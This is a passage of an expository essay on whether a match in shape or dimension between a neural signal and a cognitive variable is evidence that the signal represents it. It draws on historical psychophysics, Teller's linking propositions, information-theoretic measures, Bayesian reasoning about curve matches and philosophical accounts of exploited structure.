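# Similarity of shape and dimension as evidence that a neural signal represents a variable

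## Neural signals, cognitive variables and the isomorphism criterion

A monkey watches dots on a screen. Most jitter at random, but some drift together to the left or right, and the monkey reports their direction with an eye movement. While it decides, some cells in its parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, fire at an increasing rate, and the rate climbs more steeply when more dots drift together. According to one theory of decision-making, the animal adds up evidence for each answer until one total is large enough to act on. That running total also climbs over time, more steeply when the evidence is strong. Many neuroscientists have concluded that the cells represent accumulated evidence.

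The conclusion that a neural signal represents a variable can depend on a likeness between two curves, one from an electrode and one from a model. Researchers argue in the same way when the layout of activity across a patch of cortex looks like the layout of a perceived scene, or when activity in an artificial neural network has as many dimensions as the thing the network was built to handle. These arguments rely on the isomorphism criterion, by which researchers may say that a signal represents a variable if it resembles the variable in form. Whether the criterion is reliable depends on what "resembles" and "represents" mean, and neither word has a settled use.

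### Signals, variables and dimensions

A neural signal here means any measured activity of a brain or an artificial network. Brain cells communicate largely through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A cell's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, usually averaged over many repetitions of the same event. A tuning curve plots this average rate against some property of the stimulus. For instance, many cells in the visual cortex fire fastest when a bar of light has one tilt and more slowly as the bar rotates away from it, so their tuning curves are hump-shaped.

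Population activity is the list of firing rates of many cells at the same time. We can treat the rates of a hundred cells as a single point in a space with a hundred axes. The activations of an artificial network form the same kind of list, with one number for each unit, and most of what follows applies to both.

A cognitive variable is a quantity that, according to some theory, a system keeps track of, such as accumulated evidence, the expected value of a gamble or the state of a game board. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they get its values from a model, and different models of the same behaviour may give different values.

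"Dimension" has two distinct senses here. A stimulus dimension is a physical quantity that varies in the world, such as the frequency of a vibration against a fingertip. A neural dimension is the feature of the neural activity that varies with it. As the frequency increases, a cell might fire more spikes per second, keep its rate steady but time its spikes to the peaks of the vibration, or stop firing while other cells respond instead. Anyone who plots only firing rate against frequency is assuming that rate is the relevant neural dimension.

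### What an isomorphism is

The term "isomorphism" comes from mathematics. Vernazzani's *Psychoneural Isomorphism* starts from the algebraic definition of a homomorphism, which is a function between two sets, each with some relation among its members. The function preserves the relation, so that whenever members of the first set stand in its relation, their images in the second set stand in the corresponding one. A homomorphism can lose detail, since several members may share an image. An isomorphism keeps all the detail because it pairs the members of the two sets one to one, with none left over, and preserves the relations in both directions.

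Three lights and three imaginary cells are enough to see how this works.

| Light | Luminance (arbitrary units) | Cell P (spikes per second) | Cell Q | Cell R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 1 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Bright | 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Pairing each light with the rate it evokes in cell P gives an isomorphism between "dimmer than" and "slower than", because one light is dimmer than another if and only if it evokes a lower rate. If cell P had levelled off and fired at 20 spikes per second to both the medium and the bright light, the pairing would still have preserved the looser relation "no brighter than". It would have been a homomorphism for that relation but not an isomorphism, because two lights would have shared a rate.

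Whether a signal matches a variable depends on which relation is compared. The three lights are evenly spaced in luminance, but cell P's firing rates rise by 10 and then by 20, so they preserve the order of the lights but not their equal spacing. A claim that a signal is isomorphic to a variable is therefore incomplete unless the relations are specified.

Order by itself is also an easy test to pass. Three different rates can fall in six orders across three lights, and two of those orders rise or fall steadily, so a cell whose rates had nothing to do with luminance would look ordered a third of the time. Using more lights makes this accident rarer, but rates in ascending order still match anything else in ascending order, including the loudness of a sound or the time since a meal. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation*, raises the general worry that, with enough patience, one can find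 an isomorphism between almost any two patterns. He had asked 266 neuroscientists what they meant by representation, and 102 answered. Some used words like "map", "mirror" and "copy", which he took to imply that a representation resembles its object. Because isomorphism is so loose a notion, he could not tell whether those respondents had the same kind of likeness in mind.

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed, in a passage that Vernazzani quotes, that the relations among internal representations might match the relations among external objects. This is second-order isomorphism, and it does not require any single representation to resemble its object. Cells Q and R in the table give an example. Both fire fastest to the medium light, so neither follows luminance. But we can treat each light as a pair of firing rates and measure the distance between two lights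 by adding the difference in Q's rate to the difference in R's. Dim and medium are then 60 apart, medium and bright are 60 apart, and dim and bright are 80 apart. As with the luminances, neighbouring lights are equally far apart and the two extremes are furthest apart. Representational similarity analysis, a common method for comparing brains with models, relies on this kind of similarity.

### From Mach to Köhler

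The criterion predates single-cell recording. In 1865 the physicist Ernst Mach proposed what *Finding out about filling-in* (Pessoa, Thompson and Noë, 1998) calls his principle of equivalence. He wrote that "equal psychical processes correspond to equal physical processes, unequal to unequal ones," and that if analysis splits a mental process into several qualities, an equal number of physical processes must correspond to them. By the 1906 edition of his book on sensations, according to Vernazzani, he was looking for "similarity of form" between the physical and the mental.

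The psychologist Georg Elias Müller turned the idea into five axioms in 1896. *Linking Propositions*, a 1984 paper by the vision scientist Davida Teller reprinted in Noe and Thompson's anthology *Vision and Mind* (2002), repeats three of them from an English-language history of the field. According to these axioms, every conscious state has an underlying material process. Equal, similar or different sensations correspond to equal, similar or different processes, and vice versa. If a sensation can vary in n directions, so can the underlying process, and vice versa. A patch of colour can vary in hue, saturation and brightness, so by the last of these axioms the process underlying colour vision must also be able to vary in three ways. Present-day arguments from matching dimensionality have the same form.

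Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, gave the idea its name. His principle of isomorphism, as he worded it in 1947, requires that "the organization of experience and the underlying physiological facts have the same structure". Later readers often took this to mean more than he intended. Pessoa and colleagues point out that he had topological structure in mind, such as which parts group with which, and did not expect a picture of the scene laid out to scale in the cortex. He also did not apply the principle to sensory qualities such as colour and brightness. He tied it to a theory of physical fields in the brain, but whether that theory is true is a separate question. He called the principle a postulate in 1938, but in a late work he called it a hypothesis that has to undergo one empirical test after another.

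Mach, Müller and Köhler could not observe the brain processes they wrote about. They assumed that experience and brain processes correspond in structure, and used this assumption to infer physiology from experience. A modern researcher who can plot both a signal and a variable uses the same principle as evidence that this particular signal represents this particular variable. This is a much stronger use of the principle, because even if every mental state did correspond in structure to some brain process, a structural match with one recorded signal would not show that the signal was the right one.

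### Teller's analogy proposition

Teller defined a linking proposition as a claim that a particular mapping, or a mapping principle, holds between perceptual and physiological states. She wanted vision scientists to state such claims explicitly, because their explanations depended on them but hardly anyone wrote them down. The physiologist Giles Brindley had already reviewed the candidates in 1960 and found only one general claim rigorous enough to accept. It holds that if two stimuli send indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, they must produce indistinguishable sensations, because information lost at one stage cannot reappear at a later one.

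Teller was more permissive and sorted the propositions in use into five families. Four of them (identity, similarity, mutual exclusivity and simplicity) have the same logical form. Each starts with a statement that some property of the physiological state implies a property of the perceptual state, and one can then ask how safe its contrapositive and converse are. The identity family contains Brindley's claim. Its contrapositive, that two sensations a person can tell apart must have different underlying physiological states, is about as secure as anything in the field. Its converse, that indistinguishable sensations imply identical physiological states, is riskier, since the nervous system may discard a physiological difference before it affects experience.

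The fifth family, analogy, has a different shape. With φ for physiology and ψ for perception, Teller wrote it as:

φ "looks like" ψ → φ explains ψ

She stated this in terms of graphs, proposing that if one can plot physiological and perceptual data on meaningfully similar axes, and the two graphs have similar shapes, then the physiological phenomenon is a major causal factor in producing the perceptual one. In the other families, a scientist compares brain states with each other and sensations with each other. Here the scientist has to compare a brain state with a sensation and judge whether they are similar enough, without a rule for how similar they must be.

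Pessoa and colleagues read the arrow in the proposition as a heuristic that guides the search for major causes, not as logical entailment. On their reading, even the word "explains" is too strong. Teller did not describe the proposition in those terms, but she made the same main point. She wrote that two similar curves should not count as an explanation in themselves, and that an analogy should lead to the kinds of test applied to any other scientific claim.

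Her two main examples show how much the argument can depend on evidence beyond the similarity of the curves. In near darkness, the human eye's sensitivity varies with wavelength, and its sensitivity curve closely matches the absorption curve of rhodopsin, the pigment in the retina's rod cells. She called this a strong use of analogy because so much other evidence supports it. Rhodopsin is in the cells that catch the light, and light can start a signal only if a pigment absorbs it.

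Mach bands are her weak case. Where a surface shades gradually from dark to light, people see an illusory dark stripe at one end of the ramp and an illusory bright stripe at the other. Several experimenters recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, in cats, and some of them found dips and peaks of firing in roughly the right places. Textbooks offered this as the explanation of the stripes. Teller raised three objections:

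- *Range.* If ganglion-cell firing explains perceived brightness, the match should hold for other brightness effects too, and it should disappear whenever the stripes do. Without such checks the claim is ad hoc.
- *Homogeneity.* The experimenters recorded from one cell and moved the ramp across it. They then assumed that a whole row of cells would behave like that one. Real cells vary, and the variation might swamp a dip or a peak.
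- *Peripherality.* The retina is a long way from experience. The explanation needs the pattern to survive every later stage of processing, an assumption Teller called the "nothing mucks it up" proviso.

Without answers to these questions, Teller thought, the theory amounted to a little man inside the head who looks at the ganglion cells and sees the stripes there. Some of her colleagues conceded the objections but defended the explanation as a useful heuristic. Teller was unconvinced. She thought vision scientists were already too quick to find a superficial likeness between cells and percepts and conclude that the cells had something to do with the percepts, or even caused them.

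Teller also objected to naming a cell after the peak of its tuning curve, as when a cell in the visual cortex that fires fastest to a vertical bar is called a vertical-bar detector. A cone cell in the retina that responds most to light of 570 nanometres is not a 570-nanometre detector, because a brighter light of another wavelength can drive it just as hard. A later cell that received input from this cone alone could not distinguish the two lights. Teller argued that cortical cells also have such equivalence classes, which are sets of different stimuli that produce identical responses. The peak of a tuning curve identifies one member of one of those sets.

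Her proposition was about perception, where an observer can at least report what she sees. When researchers apply it to accumulated evidence or expected value, they have no such report to rely on, so they take the psychological curve from a model. Their conclusion also changes from "this explains what the observer sees" to "this represents the variable". Her scheme does not cover what would make the second statement true.

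### Four relations behind a claim of representation

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues classify the evidence neuroscientists offer for or against the claim that a neural signal represents a variable. They sort findings by which of four relations each establishes, namely sensitivity, specificity, invariance or functionality. In their running example, a scientist records a person's brain activity while the person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, s, is ripeness, r is the neural response, and n is any other feature that might matter, such as the apple's colour or the colour of its packaging.

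The formulas need two ideas from information theory. The entropy of a variable, H, measures how uncertain one is about its value: it is zero when the value never changes and highest when many values are equally likely. Mutual information, I(s;r), is the amount by which uncertainty about s falls once one knows r. It is symmetric, so r falls in uncertainty by the same amount once one knows s. With these in hand:

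- *Sensitivity* is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. At 1, an observer could read ripeness off the response without error.
- *Specificity* is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's own variability that goes with ripeness. At 1, ripeness accounts for everything the response does.
- *Invariance* is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where the upright bar means "given that one already knows s". At 1, once ripeness is known, the other feature accounts for none of what still varies in the response.
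- *Functionality* has no such formula. A response is functional if later processes use the information it carries, and use is a matter of cause and effect.

(A medical test also has a "sensitivity" and a "specificity", but those are rates of correct positive and negative results, and the mathematics is different.)

Two cells can have the same sensitivity and specificity for one variable but differ in their invariance to another. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so the entropy of ripeness is 1 bit. A cell responds at four equally common rates, two of which occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. The entropy of the response is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is one half. Something other than ripeness must determine which of the two available rates occurs. If it is random noise, the cell is fully invariant to the colour of the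 packaging. If it is the packaging colour, and the experimenter has varied that independently of ripeness, invariance to packaging is 0.

Whether a cell appears to represent a variable depends on which features the experimenter included in the analysis. Pohl and colleagues imagine a variety of apple whose red fruit tend to be ripe and whose green fruit are not. A cell that responds only to colour will then appear sensitive to ripeness, and anyone who left colour out of the analysis would report a ripeness cell. Their remedy is to use a variety that may be green even when ripe, so that one can hold colour fixed and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness. They call this measure conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n). For the colour cell it drops to zero, and the cell also fails the test of invariance to colour. If colour and ripeness had been perfectly correlated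 in the original apples, the formula would have given zero divided by zero, and no analysis of those apples could have separated the two.

### What a match of shape bears on

A curve that follows a variable must change as the variable changes, so a match of shape is evidence of sensitivity. But the shape itself contributes nothing to the measure, because mutual information depends only on how reliably different values of s go with different values of r, and relabeling those values leaves it unchanged. If the three lights in the earlier example are equally common and the cells are free of noise, cell P, whose rate rises with luminance, has a sensitivity of 1. Cell Q also has a sensitivity of 1. Its rates of 0, 50 and 40 do not match the shape of luminance, but three different rates are enough to identify three lights. A researcher who searched only for curves shaped like the variable would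 find cell P and miss cell Q, though both carry the same amount of information.

The shape may give some information about the code's format. A later cell receiving input from cell P could detect the bright light with one threshold, by responding to any rate above 30. With input from cell Q, it would have to respond to rates near 40 but not to rates near 50. This makes cell P's code easier to use, but it isn't evidence that anything uses the code.

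Similarity between averaged curves is very weak evidence of specificity. Published curves are usually averages over many trials, and averaging removes the variability that H(r) measures. Two cells can have the same smooth average even if one barely departs from it and the other varies widely from trial to trial with arousal, movement or noise. These cells differ in specificity and often in sensitivity.

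An experiment can show invariance only if other things vary independently of the variable of interest. The apple problem arises in this form for the parietal cells because time passes as evidence builds up, so the firing of a cell that tracked only elapsed time would also rise. Elapsed time alone can't explain why the cells' firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. But this difference could also reflect something other than evidence that builds up faster on easy trials, such as preparation of the eye movement.

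A match of shape has no bearing on whether a signal is functional. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain area into which activity spills over from the cells that matter. The area would carry information about ripeness and would even predict whether the person eats the apple, yet nothing downstream would depend on it. Its curve could match as well as that of the cells that matter. The strongest evidence of functionality comes from changing the activity while keeping the stimulus and the task the same, then observing behaviour. For the lateral intraparietal area, the part of parietal cortex where researchers have most often studied climbing activity, Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulation changed how quickly the subject reported a particular direction of motion. They count this as evidence that the area is functional as a representation of the strength of the sensory evidence.

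## How much a matching response curve can show

Suppose a cell fires faster as a light gets brighter, and its response curve has the same shape as the curve of people's brightness ratings. How strongly this match supports the claim that the cell represents perceived brightness depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the claim is true divided by the probability of a match if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the match is not evidence either way.

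### From a match to a probability

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims of this kind are true, so each claim has a 10% probability of being true before we see any curves. Suppose also that 90% of the true claims lead to a match. The table compares the results when matches are common among false claims and when they are rare.

| | False claims match 60% of the time | False claims match 5% of the time |
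|---|---|---|
| True claims with a match | 90 | 90 |
| False claims with a match | 540 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 18 |
| Probability of a claim after a match | 14% | 67% |

Bayes's theorem gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or about 14%, and multiplying them by 18 gives 2 to 1, or about 67%.

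The curves could match equally well in both columns. A correlation of 0.99 measures how close two curves are, but we also need to know how often the curves of irrelevant cells come that close. To find out, a researcher could run the same comparison on cells that play no part in the task, or compare the same cell with variables that it could not represent.

When 60% of false claims match, a failed match is more informative than a successful one. Ten true claims and 360 false ones would fail, so a failure lowers the probability from 10% to just under 3%. Weak matches can add up, but only if they are independent, and six independent matches with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would be needed to raise the claim's probability above 50%. Matches from six cells of the same type in the same region are not independent, because whatever made one curve rise probably made the others rise too.

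### Why rising curves match so easily

Many response curves rise smoothly throughout and gradually flatten. Very different formulas produce this shape. The table gives a logarithm, a power function (here, the intensity I raised to the power 0.3) and a saturating function, I/(I + 8), which levels off as a cell does when it nears its maximum rate.

| Intensity | Logarithm (base 2) | Power function (exponent 0.3) | Saturating function |
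|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 5 | 2.83 | 0.80 |

The logarithm and the power function correlate at about 0.99, and the saturating function correlates with each at least that strongly. Even a straight line, which doesn't flatten, correlates with the logarithm at 0.91.

These formulas describe different processes. Each doubling of the intensity adds 1 to the logarithm but multiplies the power function by 1.23, and the saturating function can never exceed 1. The correlation is high because it ignores differences in scale and starting point, and most of what remains is the rise that the curves share. If we rescale the logarithm and the power function to run from 0 to 1, the largest gap between them is about 0.13, at intensity 8. To tell them apart, an experiment must be able to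 detect a gap of about an eighth of the response range. Even if we keep doubling until we have eleven intensities, from 1 to 1,024, the two still correlate at 0.96. It is more useful to check whether each doubling adds a fixed amount to the response or multiplies it by a fixed factor.

Cells that have nothing to do with the variable of interest can also be expected to produce such curves, for physical reasons. A cell's firing rate cannot fall below zero or rise without limit, so its response to a growing input must eventually flatten. *Active Dendrites Enhance Neuronal Dynamic Range*, a modelling study of the branches through which a neuron receives its input, found power-like responses with exponents as small as 0.1, which could easily be mistaken for a logarithm. Its explanation applies to any excitable medium, meaning a network in which active units can activate their neighbours. If ordinary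 neural tissue produces compressed rising curves whatever its function, the probability of a match when the claim is false will often be closer to 60% than to 5%.

### What later stages can do to a curve

A transformation is monotonic if a larger input never gives a smaller output. Taking the logarithm of a positive number is monotonic, and so is squaring it. If a signal and a set of ratings both rise steadily with intensity, there is always a monotonic transformation that turns one curve into the other. To find it, we look up the intensity for each level of the signal and read off the rating at that intensity.

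Suppose a nerve's firing rate grows as stimulus intensity to the power 0.5, while people's ratings of the sensation grow as intensity to the power 0.3. The curves don't match, but a later stage that raised the firing rate to the power 0.6 would produce the ratings exactly, because exponents multiply and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So the nerve could be the only source of the sensation even though its curve doesn't match the ratings.

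A matching curve isn't sufficient either. A signal with an exponent of 0.3 might be on a side branch that has no effect on the ratings. Or it might be on the path that produces the ratings, but followed by one stage that squares it, giving an exponent of 0.6, and another that takes the square root. The final curve would still match, although neither step is linear. A researcher who recorded the squared signal would find a mismatch and might dismiss a stage that the ratings depend on.

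Davida Teller's analogy proposition permits this kind of inference from similar graphs. She and Edward Pugh described the visual system as a chain of maps, each from the states of one stage to the states of the next, with a final map from physiological states to perceptions. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, argues that the anatomy is less orderly than a chain. At least two-thirds of the possible connections between visual areas exist, so information can reach the same place by many routes. Each route may transform it differently, and we can learn little about the other stages from a match at one.

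Comparing how well a cell and a person discriminate between stimuli is often a stricter test than comparing the shapes of their response curves. Suppose a cell averages 20 spikes for one light and 24 for another, with a standard deviation of 2, so the averages are two standard deviations apart. A later stage that doubles every response gives averages of 40 and 48 and a standard deviation of 4, which leaves them two standard deviations apart. A smooth curved transformation also nearly preserves this separation when the differences are small. Later stages can add noise, but by Brindley's claim they cannot restore a lost difference. If people can reliably tell two lights apart and the cell's responses to them overlap almost completely, that cell cannot be the only source of the judgement.

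How discrimination changes with intensity can still mislead. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the intensity, so people who can just tell 100 grams from 102 need about 204 to notice a change from 200. In the model from *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, the input encodes intensity linearly in randomly timed spikes. The noise in these spikes grows with the square root of their average rate, so the noticeable difference at the input should also grow with the square root of intensity when there is little background activity. The model nevertheless produces Weber's law because the possible choices inhibit each other at a later stage, so a researcher would not find the law's form in the input.

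### Perceived intensity as a test case

In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner used people's ability to discriminate stimuli to infer that sensation grows as the logarithm of intensity. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens preferred to ask people for numbers proportional to how strong a stimulus seemed. Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, reported that for brightness, loudness, heaviness and other quantities that vary in amount, equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation. A power function has this property:

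S = kIⁿ

In Stevens' power law, S = kIⁿ, S is the rating, I is the intensity, k sets the scale and n is the exponent. Doubling the intensity multiplies the rating by 2ⁿ, whatever the starting intensity. According to RIT's course page *Stevens' Power Law*, the curve bends upwards when n is above 1 and flattens when n is below 1, and n equals 1 for the perceived length of a line. Plotting the logarithm of the rating against the logarithm of the intensity gives a straight line with slope n, so researchers have a single number to compare with a nerve's response.

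The ratings have their own later stage, in which a person converts a sensation into a number. If the sensation were the base-2 logarithm of intensity and people reported 2 raised to the power of 0.3 times the sensation, their numbers would follow a power function with exponent 0.3. Johnson, Hsiao and Blake (1996), in *Linearity as the basic law of psychophysics*, note that distinguishing the logarithmic law from the power law requires looking at the mechanisms that lead to the response. Physiology seemed to offer a way to examine those mechanisms.

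In 1965 Gerhard Werner and Vernon Mountcastle, who recorded from single touch fibres, concluded that the processing between the nerve and the spoken number must be linear because the neural and psychophysical exponents matched. If a fibre's firing rate is aIⁿ and the rating is bIⁿ, where I is the stimulus intensity and n is the same in both, the rating is b/a times the firing rate. Mountcastle and his colleagues drew the same conclusion from an experiment in which eight young adults rated stimuli like those used on the monkey hand, and their average ratings rose in a straight line. They added that how people experience the intensity of the world depends on the properties of their receptors.

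The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the ratings depend on these fibres and that n is the same for both. Even then, only the combined effect of the later stages has to be linear, since one stage could undo the curvature of another. The argument also becomes circular if a researcher chooses the relevant fibres because their exponent matches that of the ratings, then uses the match to prove that later processing is linear.

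Researchers also have to decide how close two exponents must be to count as a match. For brief indentations of hairy skin, human ratings have an exponent of about 0.4. In monkeys, the firing of slowly adapting touch fibres, which keep firing while the pressure lasts, has an average exponent of about 0.5. Researchers can treat this as agreement, given the noise and the difference between species. But if the exponents are taken literally, ratings grow as the firing rate to the power 0.8, so a tenfold increase in firing would raise the ratings only about sixfold.

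One study of taste compared nerve responses with reported sensations in the same people. The chorda tympani, a nerve that carries taste signals from the tongue, passes through the middle ear. In *A Comparison of Neural and Psychophysical Responses to Taste Stimuli in Man*, Diamant, Oakley and colleagues (1965) recorded from it in patients undergoing surgery for otosclerosis, a disease of the middle-ear bones, and collected taste ratings before the operation where they could. The nerve's response to a salt solution of 0.2 moles per litre died away completely, in about the time the patients said the taste took to fade.

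In *The relation between neural and perceptual intensity*, Borg, Diamant and colleagues (1967) obtained full data on nerve responses and judgements of intensity from two patients for different strengths of citric acid and sucrose. The two curves correlated very highly. The correlation was similarly high in a third patient for salt and citric acid, and the recordings also agreed with ratings from a larger group. Borg and colleagues took this as support for a "fundamental congruity" between neural activity and perceived intensity.

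This is better evidence than a comparison between monkeys and people, but it is still limited. There were three patients, and the electrode recorded the combined activity of the nerve, so the result doesn't show how any one fibre behaved. We would also expect many irrelevant signals to rise with the ratings and so correlate highly with them. Agreement across several substances could be stronger evidence, though the extra substances add little if all the curves have much the same shape. If ratings rise more steeply for one substance than for another and the nerve's response does too, fewer false claims would pass the test.

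Knibestöl and Vallbo (1980), in *Intensity of sensation related to activity of slowly adapting mechanoreceptive units*, made a closer comparison in touch. They recorded from single fibres in the median and ulnar nerves of human subjects while pressing on the hairless skin of the hand. The indentations varied in depth but not duration, and the subject rated each one. The neural curves did not match the ratings. *Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984), a review of this research, proposed that the central nervous system transforms the signal non-linearly and that the transformation differs from person to person.

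That explanation may well be right, but it makes a match weaker evidence. If a mismatch doesn't count against the claim because a later stage may have reshaped the curve, we should expect a true claim to produce a match less than 90% of the time. Suppose the figure is 60%, the same as for false claims in the earlier example. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a claim with a 10% probability before the match still has a 10% probability after it. Someone who accepts the taste result as confirmation but attributes the touch mismatch to a later stage needs an independent reason to expect that stage to be linear in taste but not in touch.

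Stimulating a fibre directly gives some information about the later stages. In *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*, researchers sent electrical pulses to single touch fibres. For eight fibres, faster stimulation made the felt pressure stronger. For the five tested at still higher rates, the sensation did not grow as the rate rose from 150 to 300 pulses per second, so the relation between stimulation rate and sensation was not linear over the whole range. But touching an object normally activates many fibres together, so the result doesn't settle what happens in ordinary touch.

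Other studies have also found close exponents for neurons and perception. *Multisensory-inspired modeling and neural correlates for two key binocular interactions* reports an exponent of 0.90 for neurons that respond more strongly when both eyes see a stimulus, and 0.93 for the corresponding improvement in people's sensitivity to contrast. It also cites exponents of 0.87 for neurons and 0.82 for perceived brightness from a comparison of how sound amplifies responses to light. The paper describes such agreements as coincidences that have arisen in many other comparisons.

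We can estimate how often a match would occur by accident. Suppose the exponents of irrelevant cell types are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2, the ratings have an exponent of 0.7, and a difference of up to 0.1 counts as a match. One irrelevant cell type would then match 20% of the time. If a researcher can choose among five independent types, at least one will match about 67% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to ask how many cell types and measures of activity the researcher tried.

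Work on roughness suggests a better method. Johnson and colleagues wanted to identify the neural code for roughness without assuming any law between neural activity and sensation, so they tested candidate codes for consistency. If roughness depends on a certain neural measure alone, surfaces that produce the same value of that measure should feel equally rough. A candidate fails if it gives the same value to two surfaces that people rate differently, because no transformation of that value could yield both ratings. The only hypothesis that passed was that roughness depends on how much the firing of one class of slowly adapting fibres varies across the skin. When Johnson and colleagues then plotted this measure against the ratings, the relation was linear. They took this as support for Mountcastle, and it is stronger support than matching exponents because they had not selected the code for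 its linearity.

### Newman's objection

So far the researcher has compared a familiar property of the signal, usually firing rate, with a familiar property of the stimulus or sensation. If any property or relation is allowed, a match becomes trivial. Bertrand Russell had argued that our knowledge of the external world is largely knowledge of its structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that any collection of things can have a given structure, as long as there are enough of them. If we are told only that some relation among them has that structure, we learn only how many there are.

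To prove this, we can pair the six intensities in the earlier table one-to-one with any six objects on a desk, in any way we like. We then define one object as "preceding" another whenever its partner has the lower intensity. The objects under this relation are isomorphic to the intensities under "lower than". The same construction works for the equal spacing of the logarithms or any other relation among the six intensities. It also works for any six distinct brain states, whether or not they have anything to do with light.

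A researcher who may choose any relation after seeing the data is certain to find a match, whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the match is no evidence for the claim. This makes precise Vilarroya's worry that a patient researcher can find an isomorphism between almost any two patterns. The same problem arises with artificial networks when an analyst puts no restriction on the mapping from activations to variables.

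Neuroscientists can reply that they don't invent relations in this way. "Fires faster than" is a physical relation among a cell's states, and a claim about it can be false. This rules out the trivial construction, but it doesn't explain why firing rate is the right thing to compare. A population of cells also has spike times, delays, synchrony between cells and many ways of combining them. These are all physical too, so a researcher who is free to search through them has a smaller version of the same problem.

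### Correspondences that a system exploits

The philosopher Nicholas Shea is among those who answer that the system itself determines which relation is relevant. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he argues that a structural correspondence matters for representation when the system exploits it. Roughly, this means later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the tasks the system performs.

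Shea discusses place cells, cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and a rat could plan a route by running through a sequence of them. If it does, its behaviour depends on which cells activate which, a relation that corresponds to nearness between places. The experimenter's labels for the cells might also happen to match the layout of the maze, but that match doesn't count because nothing in the rat responds to the labels.

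deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, reached a similar view from physiology. They imagine two neurons in a visual area concerned with motion. The neurons receive the same information and respond identically to every stimulus, but one of them has no axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends its output. The neuron without an axon represents something only to the experimenter, since no other cell receives its signal. deCharms and Zador therefore define representation by both content, the information in a signal, and function, the effect of the signal on later processing and behaviour.

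What a signal represents can then change while its tuning stays the same. In another example from deCharms and Zador, a neuron responds selectively to complex features of sounds, but while the animal sleeps, its signal serves only to trigger a startle at loud noises. They say that during sleep the neuron represents only the onset of a loud noise, even though an experimenter could still decode much more from its signal.

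This answers Newman's objection, because the researcher no longer chooses the relation. Whether later cells respond to firing rate, spike timing or something else depends on how they are connected and what drives them. But the researcher now has to show that later cells exploit the relation, and similar curves cannot establish that, as the example of the neuron without an axon shows. deCharms and Zador suggest looking at the random variation in each signal. If a neuron's output drives behaviour, its chance fluctuations should predict the animal's choices better than those of a neuron with no output. This test fails when the two neurons share all their noise, and then only changing their activity can distinguish them.

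The requirement that the brain exploit a likeness also limits which likeness a researcher may claim. The cell described earlier fired at rates of 10, 20 and 40 for a dim, a medium and a bright light. If the only cell receiving its output responds to rates above 30, that second cell distinguishes the bright light from the other two, but makes no use of the order of the dim and medium lights or the distances between the three rates. Swapping the dim and medium rates would change nothing downstream, although the curve would no longer rise steadily. A claim that the brain exploits the full shape of a curve needs evidence that something downstream responds to that shape, for example by adding rates or comparing the differences between them.

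A system may also use a signal without using any relation among its states. A later cell could treat each firing rate as a separate label for one light, in which case the order of the rates would not matter. The signal would still be a representation by deCharms and Zador's definition, since it carries information and has an effect, but the resemblance between the curves would play no part in this.

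The exploitation reply is weakest at identifying which quantity in the world a signal represents. Suppose a lizard has a cell that fires faster in brighter sunlight, and the lizard uses this signal to choose where to bask. If brighter places are always warmer, the order of the firing rates matches the order of both brightness and temperature, and the lizard exploits the same neural relation either way. Shea's second condition favours temperature, because basking succeeds when it warms the lizard. Someone who thinks content depends on what drives the cell would say brightness. An experiment with cool bright lamps could show which quantity controls the firing, but the two sides could agree on the result and still disagree about what the cell represents.

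## Finding which feature of neural activity carries a stimulus

In the lizard example, it was uncertain which quantity in the world a signal represented. It can also be uncertain which feature of neural activity is the signal, because several features usually vary together. If a probe vibrates against a monkey's fingertip and its frequency rises, a cell in the touch area of the cortex may fire more spikes per second, leave shorter intervals between them and produce more spikes in total by the end of the vibration. The monkey's brain could be using any of these to judge the frequency.

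To find out which feature of neural activity the brain uses to tell stimuli apart, researchers list the candidates and calculate how well an observer with access to only one of them could do it. They then compare each observer's performance with that of the real animal or person across many stimuli, and reject any feature that has no single consistent relation to behaviour.

### Listing and rejecting candidates

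Cariani and Baker (2025), in *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*, divide the candidate codes into three kinds. In a channel code, the message depends on which cells are active and how strongly, so scrambling the cells' identities would scramble the message. In a temporal pattern code, the message depends on the intervals between spikes, regardless of which cells fire them. In a latency code, it depends on when spikes arrive relative to a reference such as the start of the stimulus or the arrival of a signal from the other ear.

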